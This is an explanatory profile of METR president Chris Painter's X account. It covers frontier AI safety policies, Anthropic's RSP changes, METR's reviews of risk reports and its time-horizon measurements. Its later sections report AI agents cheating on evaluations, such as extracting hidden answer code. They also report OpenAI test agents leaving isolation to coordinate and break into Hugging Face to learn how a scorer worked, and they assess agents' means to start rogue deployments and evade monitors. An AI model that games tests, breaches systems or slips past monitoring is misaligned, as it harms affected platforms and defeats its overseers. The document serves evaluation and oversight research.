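# Chris Painter's X account (@ChrisPainterYup) on frontier AI safety policy and evaluations

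## Who is Chris Painter, and what is his X account?

Chris Painter is the President of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a US nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for abilities that could make them dangerous. He posts on X (formerly Twitter) as @ChrisPainterYup about METR's findings, the safety policies of the companies that build the most capable ("frontier") AI models, and how ready the world is for what such models may soon be able to do.

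### METR

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, formed METR in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, an explainer from September 2026. The group began as ARC Evals, part of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. According to METR's *Updates*, its list of announcements, ARC Evals announced on 19 September 2023 that it planned to leave ARC, and on 4 December 2023 that it was becoming a standalone nonprofit called METR, pronounced "meter". Readers need to search for the group's earlier work under the old name.

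Most of METR's tests concern AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools and little human direction. An agent might write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. METR gives agents demanding tasks and records how far they get on their own. According to Business Standard, the abilities METR looks for include doing long software and research tasks, finding and exploiting security holes, copying themselves or acquiring resources, speeding up AI research, and undermining the tests. METR argues for testing by outsiders because AI companies have an incentive to keep building more capable systems, which makes them poor sole judges of the danger.

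METR's work has moved further inside the companies over time. In December 2023 it was offering bounties for hard tasks to test agents on. By January 2025 it was arguing that testing a model just before release is not enough to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous before the public gets it. METR still runs pre-release tests, most recently on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), but it now also attacks the systems developers use to monitor their own agents. One METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems, in work METR published in March 2026. In October it published a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out by a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. Both exercises found vulnerabilities that nobody had described before.

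METR also publishes external reviews of AI developers' risk reports. A risk report is a developer's overall written assessment of the risks from its models and of its safeguards. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's, including the part of the August report on automated AI research, which it reviewed on 5 November 2026.

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes to analyse two questions that now guide much of this work: whether a developer's internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI automation is already speeding up the growth of capabilities inside the company. METR runs some of its evaluations with developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI, both to learn about the models and to try out ways for an outside tester to work with a company.

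Painter has described METR as "humanity's preparedness team" (quoted in Business Standard) and has called it accountable to the public and the public's well-being. That is its stated purpose, but METR can test an unreleased model or an internal monitoring system only if the company it is evaluating grants access.

### Painter's career

Before joining METR, Painter worked on machine learning for medicine and biotechnology, and then held a fellowship in technology and national security at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a Defense Department body, according to his staff biography, METR's *Chris Painter*. At METR he leads dealings with governments and AI companies, and works on expanding its risk assessments of those companies. CNAS's *Chris Painter* repeats this history and adds that he is an adjunct senior fellow in the technology and national security programme of the Center for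 a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

Chris Painter is president of METR, though many descriptions still give his earlier title of policy director. Painter (2025) introduced himself as policy director in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI posted with the date 9 February 2025. He said he had led METR's policy team for about two years, which means he started around the beginning of 2023, when METR was still part of ARC. By April 2026, the magazine Commonplace called him president on the page for its podcast episode *Measuring Machine Intelligence with Chris Painter*. He used the same title before a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*. He became president at some point in the fourteen months between the talk and the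 podcast page, so it is unclear which title he held when he wrote a post from that period, unless another source dates the change.

Painter is METR's president, but Business Standard named Barnes as its CEO in September 2026. Emma Abele was president until April 2024, when she became executive director and Barnes became head of research. METR says Painter works on its relations with governments and companies and on expanding its risk assessment work. His posts about measurements may well be informed accounts of research that colleagues did.

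His policy work has had the clearest influence. A frontier AI safety policy is a document in which a developer publishes how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and how it will handle those risks. These policies usually contain if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model reaches a stated capability, the developer will have stated safeguards in place before going further. For instance, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer might have to show that the model reliably refuses to do so and that thieves can't steal the model and remove its refusals.

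Painter said in the FAR.AI talk that METR formulated the first version of this request to companies in early 2023, with advice from ARC founder Paul Christiano and others. He also credits many others with building on the idea. METR says more modestly on its website that it "helped propose" such policies, and adds that most major AI developers have since adopted them. When Painter comments on a company's policy, he is therefore commenting on a kind of document his own organisation helped design.

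He is also close to the people who write these documents. METR "directly advises and helps many companies" in drawing up their policies, he said in the same talk. It has also tested developers' models and published verdicts on their risk reports. There are good reasons to combine these roles, because few other organizations have the staff or the access. But an adviser may be slower than an outsider to call a policy bad. On the other hand, someone who has sat through the drafting knows which clauses a company fought over.

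### The account

On 5 June 2026 the account had about 6,400 followers and followed about 1,300 others. That is a modest audience for a public platform but a respectable one for a specialist in AI evaluation. It has probably grown since then, because the later Senate hearing and METR's investigation of that summer's attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents that OpenAI was testing both brought METR attention from people who had never heard of it. There was enough interest for a general business newspaper to print an explainer.

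In the profile's biography, Painter called himself an "evals accelerationist" working on AGI preparedness. "Evals" are evaluations, the tests that METR runs. An "accelerationist" is normally someone who wants AI to advance faster, and the word became a label that people on X adopted if they thought safety advocates were holding progress back. Painter's use of it seems to be a joke with a serious point, that ways of measuring AI should improve faster, whatever one thinks about the speed of AI development. According to Business Standard, METR's most immediate concern in September 2026 was that the number of people able to evaluate AI systems independently was not growing fast enough.

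AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that could do most intellectual work about as well as people can. "Preparedness" means having the tests, security and plans ready before such systems arrive. The word commits Painter to little, since people can work on preparedness whether they expect AGI in two years or thirty, and whether or not they think companies should slow down. This fits the if-then policies he has worked on. He recommended them in his talk partly because they let people who disagree about the pace of AI agree on what to do if a given danger appears.

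### What can still be read

People without an X account can read few of Painter's posts, though a single post sometimes loads from a direct link. They used to read the rest through Nitter, free software that displayed public X posts without a login, or XCancel, a similar read-only mirror, but both have closed. X Corp. sent letters on 24 August 2026 demanding the permanent removal of Nitter sites and the project's code, and sent more on 8 September, according to zedeus (2026), Nitter's developer. By 10 October the project's main site, nitter.net, held only a notice that it was offline and an appeal for legal help. Masnick (2026), in *X Kills Nitter And Xcancel*, called the two services the last ways to read posts without X's owner watching. Masnick is not a neutral observer, since he sits on the board of Bluesky, a competing network, but the developer's notice supports his account of the closure.

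Painter's posts can still be found as originals, only some of which open, as copies on Digg (an aggregator that groups X posts by news story), and as quotations in newsletters and on discussion forums.

Posts that drew little attention are mostly missing from these sources, and so are replies. Digg's copies are attached to news stories, so a remark unrelated to any story of the day is unlikely to be there. Newsletter writers pick lines that are striking, wrong or useful to their argument, and may leave out a qualification he made in a later post.

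The missing replies are probably the most serious gap in the record, because replies are where people on X raise objections and where an author concedes a point, explains what he meant or declines to answer. The surviving posts are mostly Painter's opening statements. They can show that he held a view on a given day, but it is much harder to tell from them whether he kept it after someone pushed back. They also can't establish how often he writes about a subject or whether he has been silent on it. If they contain no criticism of a particular company, he may never have made any, or he may have made it in a reply that few people saw.

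Different kinds of surviving posts can establish different things. Announcements of METR's work are the easiest to handle because the work is public and dated. For example, readers can compare a post about the evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 with the summary METR published on 22 September 2026. Such a post is mainly useful for showing which result Painter chose to put first.

Explaining a finding is riskier because a measurement that takes pages of caveats has to fit into a few sentences, and the caveats are usually left out. METR published a note in August 2025 on the tradeoffs of communicating surprising or nuanced results. Where a post and a METR report differ, the report is the better source for what METR found, though the post better shows what Painter thought it meant.

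His comments on companies need the most context, partly because of METR's advisory work and partly because METR handles confidential material from the developers it works with, under rules it described in February 2026. Painter may know things about a company's models or safeguards that he can't post, so outsiders often can't tell whether a mild comment from him reflects a mild opinion or an obligation to keep quiet.

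Recruiting posts are different again, because a job advertisement makes no testable claim about AI. But the need to recruit can still influence the other posts. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months before August 2026, yet Barnes told Business Insider that it was struggling to hire enough researchers. A post about how few people can do this work may be accurate, but it also helps METR recruit.

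METR publishes its findings in its own name, with the contributors listed. @ChrisPainterYup is Painter's personal account, and what he writes there is not automatically METR's position. But he runs METR's relations with the companies and governments that read his posts, and they are unlikely to distinguish his views from METR's.

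## What does Painter say about if-then commitments and company safety policies?

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dated 14 May 2025, contains an if-then commitment that the company has had to act on. It set a capability threshold, CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies, gives the full wording.

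Evaluators can't hand novices a model and see whether they produce a weapon, so they use substitute tests. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices, checked how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. Someone then has to judge whether the results mean a model has crossed the threshold.

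If a model crossed the line, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft. For ordinary users, Anthropic built classifiers, programs that screen what users type and what the model writes, and block dangerous material. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to hold the model back. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the old rule also required Anthropic to stop training the model unless it could be certain the model was safe.

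Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model to trigger ASL-3. Evaluators had found that it might be able to help novices build biological weapons, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a news report from the day of the release. Anthropic released the model with the ASL-3 safeguards in place, so it did not have to choose between halting and breaking its commitment.

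OpenAI divides the last step in two. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, a model that could help novices create known biological or chemical threats reaches the "High" threshold, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process of making one without human help, reaches the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. The difference matters because a company can use a model internally, or have it stolen, long before releasing it.

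### Painter's case for red lines

Painter argued for if-then commitments at length in the February 2025 FAR.AI talk, where he called the thresholds "conditional red lines". He argued that even people who think dangerous capabilities are far away or imaginary have no reason to object, because if they are right, the company never has to act.

This is a good argument, but it depends on the test distinguishing a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one. A sceptic who expects false alarms does have something to lose. Painter says companies often raise a version of this worry with METR, asking whether a test measures added danger or only shows that a model can do what a determined person could already do with a search engine. OpenAI's threshold addresses this by comparing a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

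Painter also argues that red lines give security and safety teams more power inside a company. Executives tend to see the teams that make models more capable as the source of new products, he said, and the security and safety teams as nice to have. With a red line, unfinished security work could one day stop the next model. He said he had seen companies hire more people and pay more attention to security as a result. He gave no names or figures, but Anthropic later reported a similar effect, saying its policy had pushed it to build better classifiers. Painter and Anthropic both have an interest in the policies looking useful, but the classifiers do exist, and Anthropic says it has kept improving them since May 2025.

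The strongest security levels are much harder to promise. Many companies base their security tiers on a report about protecting model weights by RAND, a US research organisation. The report's third level, SL3, is roughly enough to keep out hackers who don't work for a government, and the levels above it are meant to keep out states. Painter said people disagree about whether a company can keep states out at all, or for how long.

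He thinks the capability most likely to call for that level is automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI. Earlier policies paid more attention to autonomous replication, in which a system spreads across the internet and perhaps funds itself through fraud, but Painter said he had become more worried about automated research. Once a company's models can improve themselves, it can no longer put a limit on how fast they will progress. It then can't confidently say that they are below the other thresholds, such as those for helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

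Cost is another obstacle. Some companies have reached the frontier of AI research with fewer than 30 employees, and someone told Painter that meeting the security requirements might mean taking all of them off research. He asked the security researchers in the audience to find ways to make strong protection cheap. This is probably the most practical advice in the talk, since a company that can afford its safeguards has less reason to abandon them.

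Painter also discussed what should happen if stopping seems worse than continuing. For example, a developer might reach a red line without adequate safeguards when a rival abroad already has an equally dangerous model. Under an escape clause in METR's early proposal, the developer could continue but would have to notify the authorities, argue for state intervention, and tell its employees and the public that the danger was no longer hypothetical. Painter wanted companies to spell out these duties, which he thought existing policies had left vague.

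When an audience member asked how likely this was, he declined to give a number but said it was quite likely that developers would feel pressure to cross their own red lines because someone else had. He worried most that they would keep pretending to manage the risk. So he welcomed a line in Google's newly updated framework that, as he remembered it, made the company's adherence depend on others doing the same. He argued that if several companies admit they can't hold to the rules alone, governments at least have a coordination problem they may know how to solve.

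An escape clause makes a red line much weaker, because every developer in a race can cite another as a reason to invoke the clause. Painter's answer depends on governments acting when companies raise the alarm. When a UK government representative asked him what a company could realistically request, he avoided specifics. He said he didn't want voluntary promises to become the ceiling, since governments could be stricter with companies than companies had been with themselves.

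### What the companies have promised

METR has promoted these policies from the start. On 26 September 2023, a week after Anthropic published the first RSP, METR published a post describing the basic components of such policies and why it found them promising for reducing catastrophic risks. Sixteen companies agreed to write policies of this kind at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve had published one. METR's comparison looks for nine elements in them:

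| Element | Policies that include it | Developers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
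| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | none |

Every company promises safeguards, oversight and updates, but only seven have both a capability threshold and conditions for halting development. Together, these make up the full if-then commitment that Painter described. The counts also don't measure quality, so a company with a vague halting condition gets the same credit as one with a precise condition.

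The policies also differ on which dangers they cover. Nearly all cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks in some form. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon name automated AI research, the danger Painter worries about most. Meta's policy covers cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

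Companies that name the same danger still set different thresholds for it. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, worries about a person with only introductory biology experience. Microsoft's "High" level includes a model that gives meaningful help to someone with a science education trying to make a known weapon, or to a PhD-level expert trying to make a new one. Meta asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" an attack, so it could conclude that its model is below the threshold if a rival's model offers the same help. Two companies could therefore get the same result from the same test on similar models but have different obligations.

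METR's *Published company policies* lists current and past versions of these documents. METR says the list is meant to make them easier to compare and criticize, and warns that a listing isn't an endorsement. The same page offers example drafts.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

All twelve companies reserve the right to update their policies, and on 24 February 2026 Anthropic used that right to replace its if-then system with RSP 3.0. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons, one of which was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before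 they finish.

Governments had also moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, Anthropic thought it might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone. It cited RAND's view that SL5, the level meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, is "currently not possible". The company could have made compliance easy by defining its higher levels loosely, but said that would have defeated the purpose.

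RSP 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic says the roadmap's goals are not hard commitments, but it will publicly grade itself on them. One goal is to keep central records of all its critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

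Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months. The report must describe where Anthropic's own measures fall short of what it recommends for the industry. In some circumstances, outside experts appointed by Anthropic must publicly review the report, with access to a version that has few or no redactions. Anthropic said in February that its models didn't yet require such a review, but that it was already running trials.

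The announcement does not use the word "pause", but Semafor opened its report with the news that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development. Semafor also quoted an Anthropic executive, who had told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Defenders of the change added that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had specifically mentioned that other developers might not make similar promises. On this view, Anthropic's mistake was to let people think the policy was binding.

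Critics drew a harsher conclusion from the same fact: if a company can rewrite a condition whenever it becomes inconvenient, it never committed to anything, and whether it would pause always depended on what its leaders wanted at the time. In an earlier example, Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4, the next safety level, by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4, Obsolete reported that it hadn't fully done so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did contain thresholds for ASL-4. It had disclosed the change, but in a marked-up PDF linked from its page of past versions, where few people were likely to find it.

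Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on his blog thezvi, that Anthropic was replacing hard barriers to release with arguments it found reasonable. He credited the company for doing so openly, which he thought much better than quietly changing the rules just before a launch. In a follow-up post, he said the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

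In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, say their first reaction to the new policy was rather negative, mainly because dropping the pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive because the roadmap and risk reports make the company more transparent, though both still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse.

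The critics go too far if they mean that the old policy had no effect. Backing out hurt Anthropic's reputation somewhat, and the company says the policy produced real safeguards. But Anthropic also says it could meet ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, and it withdrew the pledge before reaching levels that might have been ruinously expensive, so the commitment was never tested when it would have mattered most.

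Painter gave his talk a year before RSP 3.0, so he wasn't commenting on that change, but the talk offers a standard for judging it. He wanted developers to stop pretending if they could no longer keep to their red lines, and to say publicly which rules they wished everyone had to follow. Anthropic did both. But his escape clause also required the developer to tell governments and the public that the risk was already intolerable, whereas Anthropic said the evidence was too ambiguous to make a strong case.

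A law could make such promises harder to withdraw. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Anthropic addresses this requirement partly through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complained that this framework is weaker than the RSP and has no binding provisions on models used internally, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic calls the RSP voluntary and has kept revising it. METR's index listed version 3.4 as the latest on 19 November 2026, the fourth update in nine months.

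### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

With the pause gone, much depends on whether outsiders can tell when Anthropic misjudges its own risks. Painter asked for this kind of scrutiny in 2025. He worried that companies would publish long test results that nobody competent read, and he cited his colleague Luca Righetti's work on OpenAI's biological tests. A company can show that a model is not dangerous by giving it harder and harder tasks until it fails. Painter thought companies too easily slipped into reporting a general exploration of the model as if it had found the limit of what the model could do.

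METR reviewed a pilot report on sabotage by Anthropic's models in October 2025, before RSP 3.0 existed. In March, METR (2026) reviewed both the February version of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's revision of it.

The clearest example of what a review can do is METR's (2026) assessment, published in May, of one section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low, because if the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, it couldn't automate research in other fields either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because Opus 4.6 had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests.

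METR considered the survey weak evidence. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", a meaningful error in a sample of 16. More fundamentally, the argument addressed only full automation, but AI could add to the danger by greatly speeding up research even while people still did part of the work.

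METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of Opus 4.6 automating an important field. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the published evidence alone. Anthropic therefore seems to have been right about the model, but its published case did not justify its confidence. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, so the review had some effect. The RSP 3.0 announcement mentions no further consequence for an unfavourable review, such as delaying a model.

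Anthropic published its next risk report in August. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one part of it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages but did neither, and the reviewers say its feedback didn't change their conclusions.

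METR had far more access for the section on automated research, including extensive non-public data and, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), interviews with staff. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had changed its threshold for this danger since February. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

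Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she said that, based on her reading of their findings and the RSP, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Under the old kind of policy, this disagreement would have been about whether the company had to stop. Outsiders can't easily settle it because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk.

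Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the RSP.

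## What do the posts say about METR's findings, and do the findings bear it out?

In a post on X, Painter compared AI agents of the kind METR evaluates to a student who cheats on tests. Readers could misread the comparison if they don't know what METR had measured. Much of the evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which METR published in May.

### Agents inside four companies

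Between 16 February and 16 March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly capabilities were growing. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which confidential facts could be published, and then wrote the public report.

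METR examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (the harmful things agents were able to do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the company's safeguards). METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be very hard to shut down. It expected the risk to grow within months.

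This conclusion is about what agents could have done, but someone who reads only a one-line summary might think METR had caught a rogue deployment in progress.

The best-known numbers are harder to interpret. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) is a knowledge-graph summary on a third-party site, so it is weaker evidence than METR's own text. It lists 44 documented incidents of misalignment, but readers can't turn that count into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. It also reports that 16% of the agents' apparent successes on hard tasks involved cheating. The rate across all attempts could be different, because this figure leaves out the attempts that failed.

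Monitors caught more than 80% of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios, according to URIBurner. How much protection that provides depends on whether an agent needs to evade the monitors only once, and whether staff would shut it down after catching it once.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the pilot exercise "the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development to date". That may well be true, since there are few others to compare it with. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit some of its reports for approval, but this time the companies had no right to approve the public report. They could still remove confidential details, and any company could have left the pilot without the public finding out. METR also says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite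 comparisons between companies. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

### Is a cheating student a good comparison?

The comparison fits METR's tests well. METR counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any other public model it had run with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. A student who finds the answer sheet does roughly the same thing, and in both cases the score is no longer a reliable measure of ability.

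The comparison with a cheating student works less well as an account of motive, where it is probably too harsh on the model. People usually assume that a student who cheats knows the rules, wants the grade and is hiding something, but METR's definition of cheating requires none of this. METR also believes that the prompts in its own test setup can influence how often a model cheats, so part of the rate may be due to the setup.

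It may also be too reassuring. Most students who cheat in an exam don't break into the exam board, but OpenAI agents did something close to that in July, when they broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR investigated, and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

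METR described its investigation as brief, and it inferred the motive from how the agents behaved and reasoned. People had started these agents for a test, so the incident doesn't show that agents can keep a rogue deployment going. It does show that an urge to do well on a test can lead to harm well outside it, and that the agents can act together, which a single cheating student can't do. OpenAI seems to have taken the incident seriously. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time the company recorded on safety and alignment research rose by 77% from January to September, with growth picking up after the company responded to the attack.

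### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's best-known measurement is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model is estimated to complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method.

METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. Where it has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.

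METR then runs the AI agent six times on each task and looks for cheating, first with software and then with human reviewers. Next it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here slopes downwards, to predict the chance of success from the length of the task. One way of writing the curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%.

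If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, an 80% chance of completing a 3-hour task and a 20% chance of completing a 48-hour task. METR estimates b from each model's results, so the actual numbers differ, but the example shows why the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one.

The time horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often take it for the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent may succeed consistently on some tasks as long as its horizon and fail consistently on others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

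### Claude Opus 4.6 and the top of the scale

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That was twice the figure for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, leaving few failures. The estimate could be too low by a factor of more than five, but too high by only a factor of about two and a half. The bottom of the interval is below the estimate for GPT-5.2, so the apparent leap could be partly noise.

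METR staff shared this caveat on X. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein, a METR researcher who co-wrote the original paper. Any post that gives the 12-hour figure without the interval leaves out how uncertain METR knew the estimate to be.

METR had already tried to extend the scale. In January it introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 (METR, 2026). By METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), models had nearly exhausted the larger set too. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

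GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. If METR counts a cheating run as a success, it credits the model with work it didn't do. If it counts the run as a failure, it assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which may be wrong. Dropping the run leaves METR with less evidence, probably about the hardest tasks. Adding tasks wouldn't solve this unless the new ones were harder to cheat on. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve what METR published about this evaluation, so the evaluation was less independent than the Frontier Risk Report.

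### Objections to the chart

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the time-horizon chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. His two main complaints are that the tasks are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers doing them.

METR largely accepts the first. Its researchers had listed ways their tasks differ from real work. A computer can score every task, which rules out many that call for judgement. The agents don't have to cooperate or compete with other agents, they seldom have to use a limited resource well, and few tasks involve severe consequences for a mistake. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

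METR responds by limiting what it claims about the number. It says a new hire or freelancer with little background could do a two-hour task in two hours, and that an employee who already knows the project might be much faster. In a January note on the method's limits (METR, 2026), one of the chart's main authors said that many people overstate the chart's precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support, but that he still believed in the core results.

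Witkin's complaint about the human sample can be partly tested. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the calculation while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Accounting for people who failed a task raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's timings are systematically wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 12 hours could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

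But the doubling time, the time it takes the best horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every version. If METR's testers were all twice as slow as they should have been, every model's horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and the rate of growth would be the same. A bias affects the trend only if it changes with the length of the task. That could happen if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check. This is one new forum analysis, with code written almost entirely by AI, but its logic is sound. Witkin seems to be right that the hours are unreliable, though he goes too far in suggesting that the chart offers little of substance.

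In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects to the 50% bar because a model that fails half the time isn't reliable. He adds that at 80% or 95%, METR's existing tasks still leave plenty of room for improvement. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. It expects higher reliability levels to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That's a reasonable guess about the trend, but Marcus is right that an employer who needs work to be correct nearly every time can't use the headline number to judge whether a model is reliable enough.

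The forum post *How to game the METR plot* makes a more technical objection, that fitting a logistic curve produces the steady exponential trend almost automatically. A new model that solves one more long task gets a longer horizon from the fit, and METR tends to add models that it expects to advance the frontier. This helps explain why a few tasks can produce a jump of several hours. But the doubling time also depends on when companies build models that solve the next task, and the curve fitting doesn't determine those dates.

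Evidence from real work casts more doubt on the chart. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about AI use inside their companies. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. So they were still failing more than half the time on tasks much shorter than the 12 hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 eight months earlier. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

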